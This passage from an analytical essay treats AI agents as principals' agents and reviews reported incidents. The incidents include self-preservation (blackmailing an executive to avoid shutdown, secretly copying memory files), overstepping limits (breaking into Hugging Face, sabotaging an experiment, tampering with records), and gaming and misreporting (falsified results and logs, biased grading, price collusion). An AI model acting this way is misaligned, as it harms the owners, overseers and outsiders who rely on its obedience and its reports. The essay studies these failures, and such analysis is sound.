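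Kolt doubted that money would motivate an AI agent. Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent needs computing power and other resources to pursue whatever goal it has, so the threat of losing them should influence it even if it does not enjoy money. The same reasoning makes other researchers worry that AI agents will seek power. If AI agents have lasting goals that resources would serve, fines can influence them, but an agent that owns nothing may still try to gain control of those resources. If their goals end with each task, they are less dangerous, but a fine next year will not deter them.

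The A-corp would reproduce the separation of ownership and control almost exactly. Arbel and colleagues expect that AI managers will share real authority only with systems that have the same goals, and that A-corps that choose badly will run out of money. They see this as an advantage, because an organisation with consistent goals responds predictably to the law. But the managers Means described also chose like-minded colleagues, which is how they became hard to remove.

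Owners would keep some power because, as Arbel and colleagues note, an owner who dislikes how the AI managers spend the money could pay out all the assets as dividends and close the A-corp. If the A-corp is profitable, she might prefer to let the managers spend some of its money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. That would be an agency rent, and it could grow as the business became more dependent on its managers. The owner's power therefore depends largely on whether she can cancel the key without the managers' help.

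One obvious danger is a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel. Arbel and colleagues answer that A-corps would hold their assets where courts can see and confiscate them. They add that a lawful way to gain resources would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps that profit from a stable legal order would help defend it.

Suppose obeying the law is worth 100 to an AI system, a successful rebellion is worth 1,000 and a failed one is worth nothing. The system does better to rebel if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. If A-corps raise the value of obeying to 300, that threshold rises to 30 per cent. But the property that makes obeying more rewarding may also help a rebellion succeed, and a system strong enough to ignore the courts has no reason to fear confiscation. Other A-corps might then resist it, or join it if they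 share its goals.

A slower danger is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because AI systems do more of the work that matters. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who have lost their jobs, and voters could keep AI out of critical industries or allow A-corps to grow only if they have behaved well. These remedies require governments to stay independent of the companies they tax and license, but in Christiano's scenario, corporations capture their regulators in pursuit of profit.

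## What AI agents have done with delegated authority

Since 2025, AI companies and outside researchers have given AI agents jobs, passwords and money and recorded what the agents did. Three facts about each case bear on the hope for low-power agents: whether the agent exceeded its authority, whether it tried to keep control or avoid replacement, and whether it gained anything lasting.

### Models that learned of their replacement

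In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study called *Agentic Misalignment*. The study placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where they could read the company's email and act without asking anyone. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle Johnson was about to have it shut down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

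The researchers also tested two triggers separately, a threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new direction, and found that either was enough on its own. When goals conflicted, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time, even if nobody planned to replace them.

A model whose only goal is its task has a reason to resist a successor with a different task. But some models blackmailed the executive even when the successor would pursue the same goal more effectively. A few wrote that they distrusted the successor's intentions. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical, which looks more like a habit than reasoning about the task.

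heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes the company's belief that the cause of such a habit was "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". This supports the objection that the models were playing a part they knew from fiction. Even so, an agent with access to real email can do harm while playing that part.

The objection that the scenarios were contrived is stronger. The researchers said they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real jobs usually offer other ways out (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would blackmail someone at work. Vague instructions also contributed. When the researchers told models not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage, blackmail fell from 96 to 37 per cent, though in the remaining cases the models disobeyed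 an explicit order.

Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded it was a test. The researchers did not assign these beliefs, so the belief may not have caused the whole difference. At the lower rate, an owner who ran ten independent tests, all of which the agent recognised as tests, would see no blackmail about half the time.

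Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, describe this kind of problem as adverse selection, in which an agent has information about its own type that the principal lacks when she delegates. They recommend tests that can distinguish superficial good behaviour from robust good behaviour, but a test does this badly if the agent can recognise it.

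### What changed in newer models

No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. The company first trained a model on good responses to situations much like the test, which only reduced misconduct from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding the ethical reasoning behind each response reduced it to 3 per cent. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Those conversations did not resemble the test, so the model had probably learned more than how to pass it.

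Some of the improvement may still depend on models recognising that they are being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed the internal signals by which Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises an evaluation, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent.

Lynch and colleagues also looked for new failures. In one simulation, an agent objected to an experiment that would have removed another model's ability to withdraw its consent, but managers at an AI laboratory overruled the agent and told it to proceed. In another, a founder who was closing his company asked an agent to tidy up records that showed a $35,000 payment to himself. In a third, an agent discovered that its employer was publishing a misleading safety result. For some of the models, the table gives the number of runs out of 20 in which each misbehaved.

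| Model | Blocked or altered the experiment without permission | Tampered with the founder's records | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 (11 secretly) | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 19 | 0 |

Most models that interfered with the experiment told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro often made the run look successful when the intended change had not happened, and in the main example it admitted this only when asked directly.

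The agents that tampered with the records did what the founder asked, which harmed the investors. Grok 4.3 seldom overruled its managers but nearly always helped the founder hide the payment. An obedient agent can therefore strengthen a manager against the people whose money he holds, while gaining nothing.

These figures are not a ranking of the models, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted them against particular models. Also, 12 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 runs of the laboratory scenario included a remark that the model might be in a test.

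The clearest attempt to avoid replacement came in a simulation where Gemini was instructed to comply gracefully if told to shut down. When an operator told it to shut down, it first copied its memory files to a public page and asked readers to make more copies. The operator objected, and Gemini removed the public request but made a secret copy. The gain would have been small, because memory files do nothing until somebody runs a model with them, but the copy would have remained after the shutdown.

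Models that grade other models' behaviour can also influence how later models are trained. Lynch and colleagues asked several models to grade transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's order on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance. The correct grade was "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong grade 85.6 per cent of the time when told that the correct grade would be used to train future models out of refusing, but only 16.7 per cent of the time when told that the opposite grade would have this effect.

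When allowed to decline to grade, the Claude models mostly did, but several still gave wrong grades, in up to 26.7 per cent of cases. In the original version, GPT-5.5 gave the wrong grade only 11.1 per cent of the time, although the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were especially likely to defend. A model that grades training material like this helps to select its successors, much as the managers Means described did through the proxy system. An owner who uses one model to supervise another cannot assume that the supervisor will report what it finds.

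### Agents that run a shop

Tests in which agents run small businesses are closer to a manager's ordinary work. In an early trial, one agent ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices and another acted as its chief executive. According to Futurism, they started with 1,000 dollars and ended in financial ruin after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Jensen and Meckling would have suspected a human manager of ordering these as perquisites, but the agent had no use for any of them, so the waste was bad management.

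Agents have become better at running businesses. Lynch and colleagues mention an office shop that an AI agent now runs at a profit. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a year, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and dealing with refunds and late deliveries. The agent's score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

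In the latest version of a vending simulation with competing businesses, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. They soon began to coordinate prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

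Whether the agents exceeded their authority depends on what an owner would expect without saying so. Price-fixing is illegal in many countries, and most owners would expect an agent to know that. But *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* points out that the models knew they were in a simulation, that their aim was profit, and that nobody enforced any rules, so they may have treated the exercise as a game. The same source reports worse conduct when agents competed than when each ran a business alone.

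The agents kept none of the money for themselves, but a score based on the final balance does not measure whether an agent would hand the cash to its owner halfway through the year or cooperate with a replacement. Jensen's theory of free cash flow depends on these decisions, and a vending test could include both.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. It gave tens of thousands of agents separate tasks and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

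Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The agents had clearly exceeded their authority, and the investigators found that the agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside the scope of their task.

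The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and the agents had found a shortcut to the answers. They believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly. OpenAI used no such check, and the shortcut answers would have earned full marks.

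This is good evidence that an agent can overreach without wanting power for its own sake. The agents acquired power over other people's computers to get a passing grade. An impossible task, a score and great persistence were enough to lead them to do it. A human manager who preferred the quiet life that Bertrand and Mullainathan described would probably have given up.

Many of these agents also acted against their own continuation. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks or end their runs, because the results might help the others. One coordinating agent had recruiters look for volunteers with little time left, and the recruiters sometimes pressed agents hard. This behaviour fits badly with a general drive for self-preservation and better with a tendency to cooperate with other agents. That tendency may come from training, since a researcher told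 the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations.

The agents made little visible effort to keep control of Hugging Face's systems. Most of the runs ended on 12 July, probably because an outside process stopped them. When Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later, the agents whose reasoning Wijk and colleagues quote noted that their access had expired, then waited or told the others. But in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents falsified records of actions. As far as the investigators could tell, these falsifications were small experiments aimed at the scorer. Whatever their purpose, they could mislead an owner who depends on such records.

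No individual agent gained anything that lasted, but the group left behind the message board. A later set of agents rediscovered it and adopted one of its methods for proving who had sent a message. Knowledge passed from one set of agents to the next can give them a lasting ability to control resources, even if each agent runs for only a few days and owns nothing.

OpenAI had already erased an earlier message board, according to Wijk and colleagues. In late June, agents had gained administrator access to an internal store of software packages, where they were also leaving one another messages. In early July, the company paused some evaluations while it dealt with the weakness, and switching to a fresh copy of the store wiped the messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were misusing the store to communicate again.

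The judgement about motives rests on more than a thousand transcripts that include the agents' private reasoning, but the investigators could not read so much text themselves and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents involved. They warned that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made their account too charitable. OpenAI also limited the inquiry. According to The Decoder, the inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse, and METR thinks a full investigation should answer both.

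### Tests that reached real companies by mistake

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and reported three incidents, the first in April, in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, were running without the monitoring that Anthropic normally adds to its products. The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner that left the test connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

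The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the number of cases later rose to four, all in tests built by the same partner. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. An employee who attacks what his employer calls a practice target has not knowingly exceeded his authority, even if the target turns out to be real. These cases are therefore weak evidence that the agents wanted anything beyond their task, and the accounts describe no attempt to avoid replacement or keep access to the systems they had reached. The cases are better evidence that owners may give an agent more access than they realise.

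A faulty test does not explain every case. Lynch and colleagues describe a real one in which a volunteer software maintainer rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The agent's operator had given it broad permissions, but the volunteer was entitled to refuse the contribution.

### Work within limits

Most of what agents do attracts no attention because nothing goes wrong. Even in the scenarios that Lynch and colleagues designed to provoke failures, ten of the twelve models never secretly sabotaged the laboratory experiment in a combined 200 runs. In 260 runs of the scenario about the misleading safety result, across 13 models, agents leaked confidential information only nine times, although many raised the matter inside the company.

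Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a search of recent internal tests for cases where a model had broken out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In tests run inside the company's sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no model that had broken out to reach outside systems. Some models had exploited mistakes in how people had set up the sandbox, but they compromised nothing beyond it. Anthropic has since added a system that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person.

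*Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that monitoring found fewer than 0.01 per cent of Claude Mythos Preview's responses involved getting around a restriction. That rate is reassuring for a single request, but the risk accumulates over a long task. If the true rate were 0.01 per cent and each response carried the same independent risk, a 1,000-response task would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one such act. Many of these acts would probably be minor, and an owner who checks the work along the way could catch some of them before they did damage.
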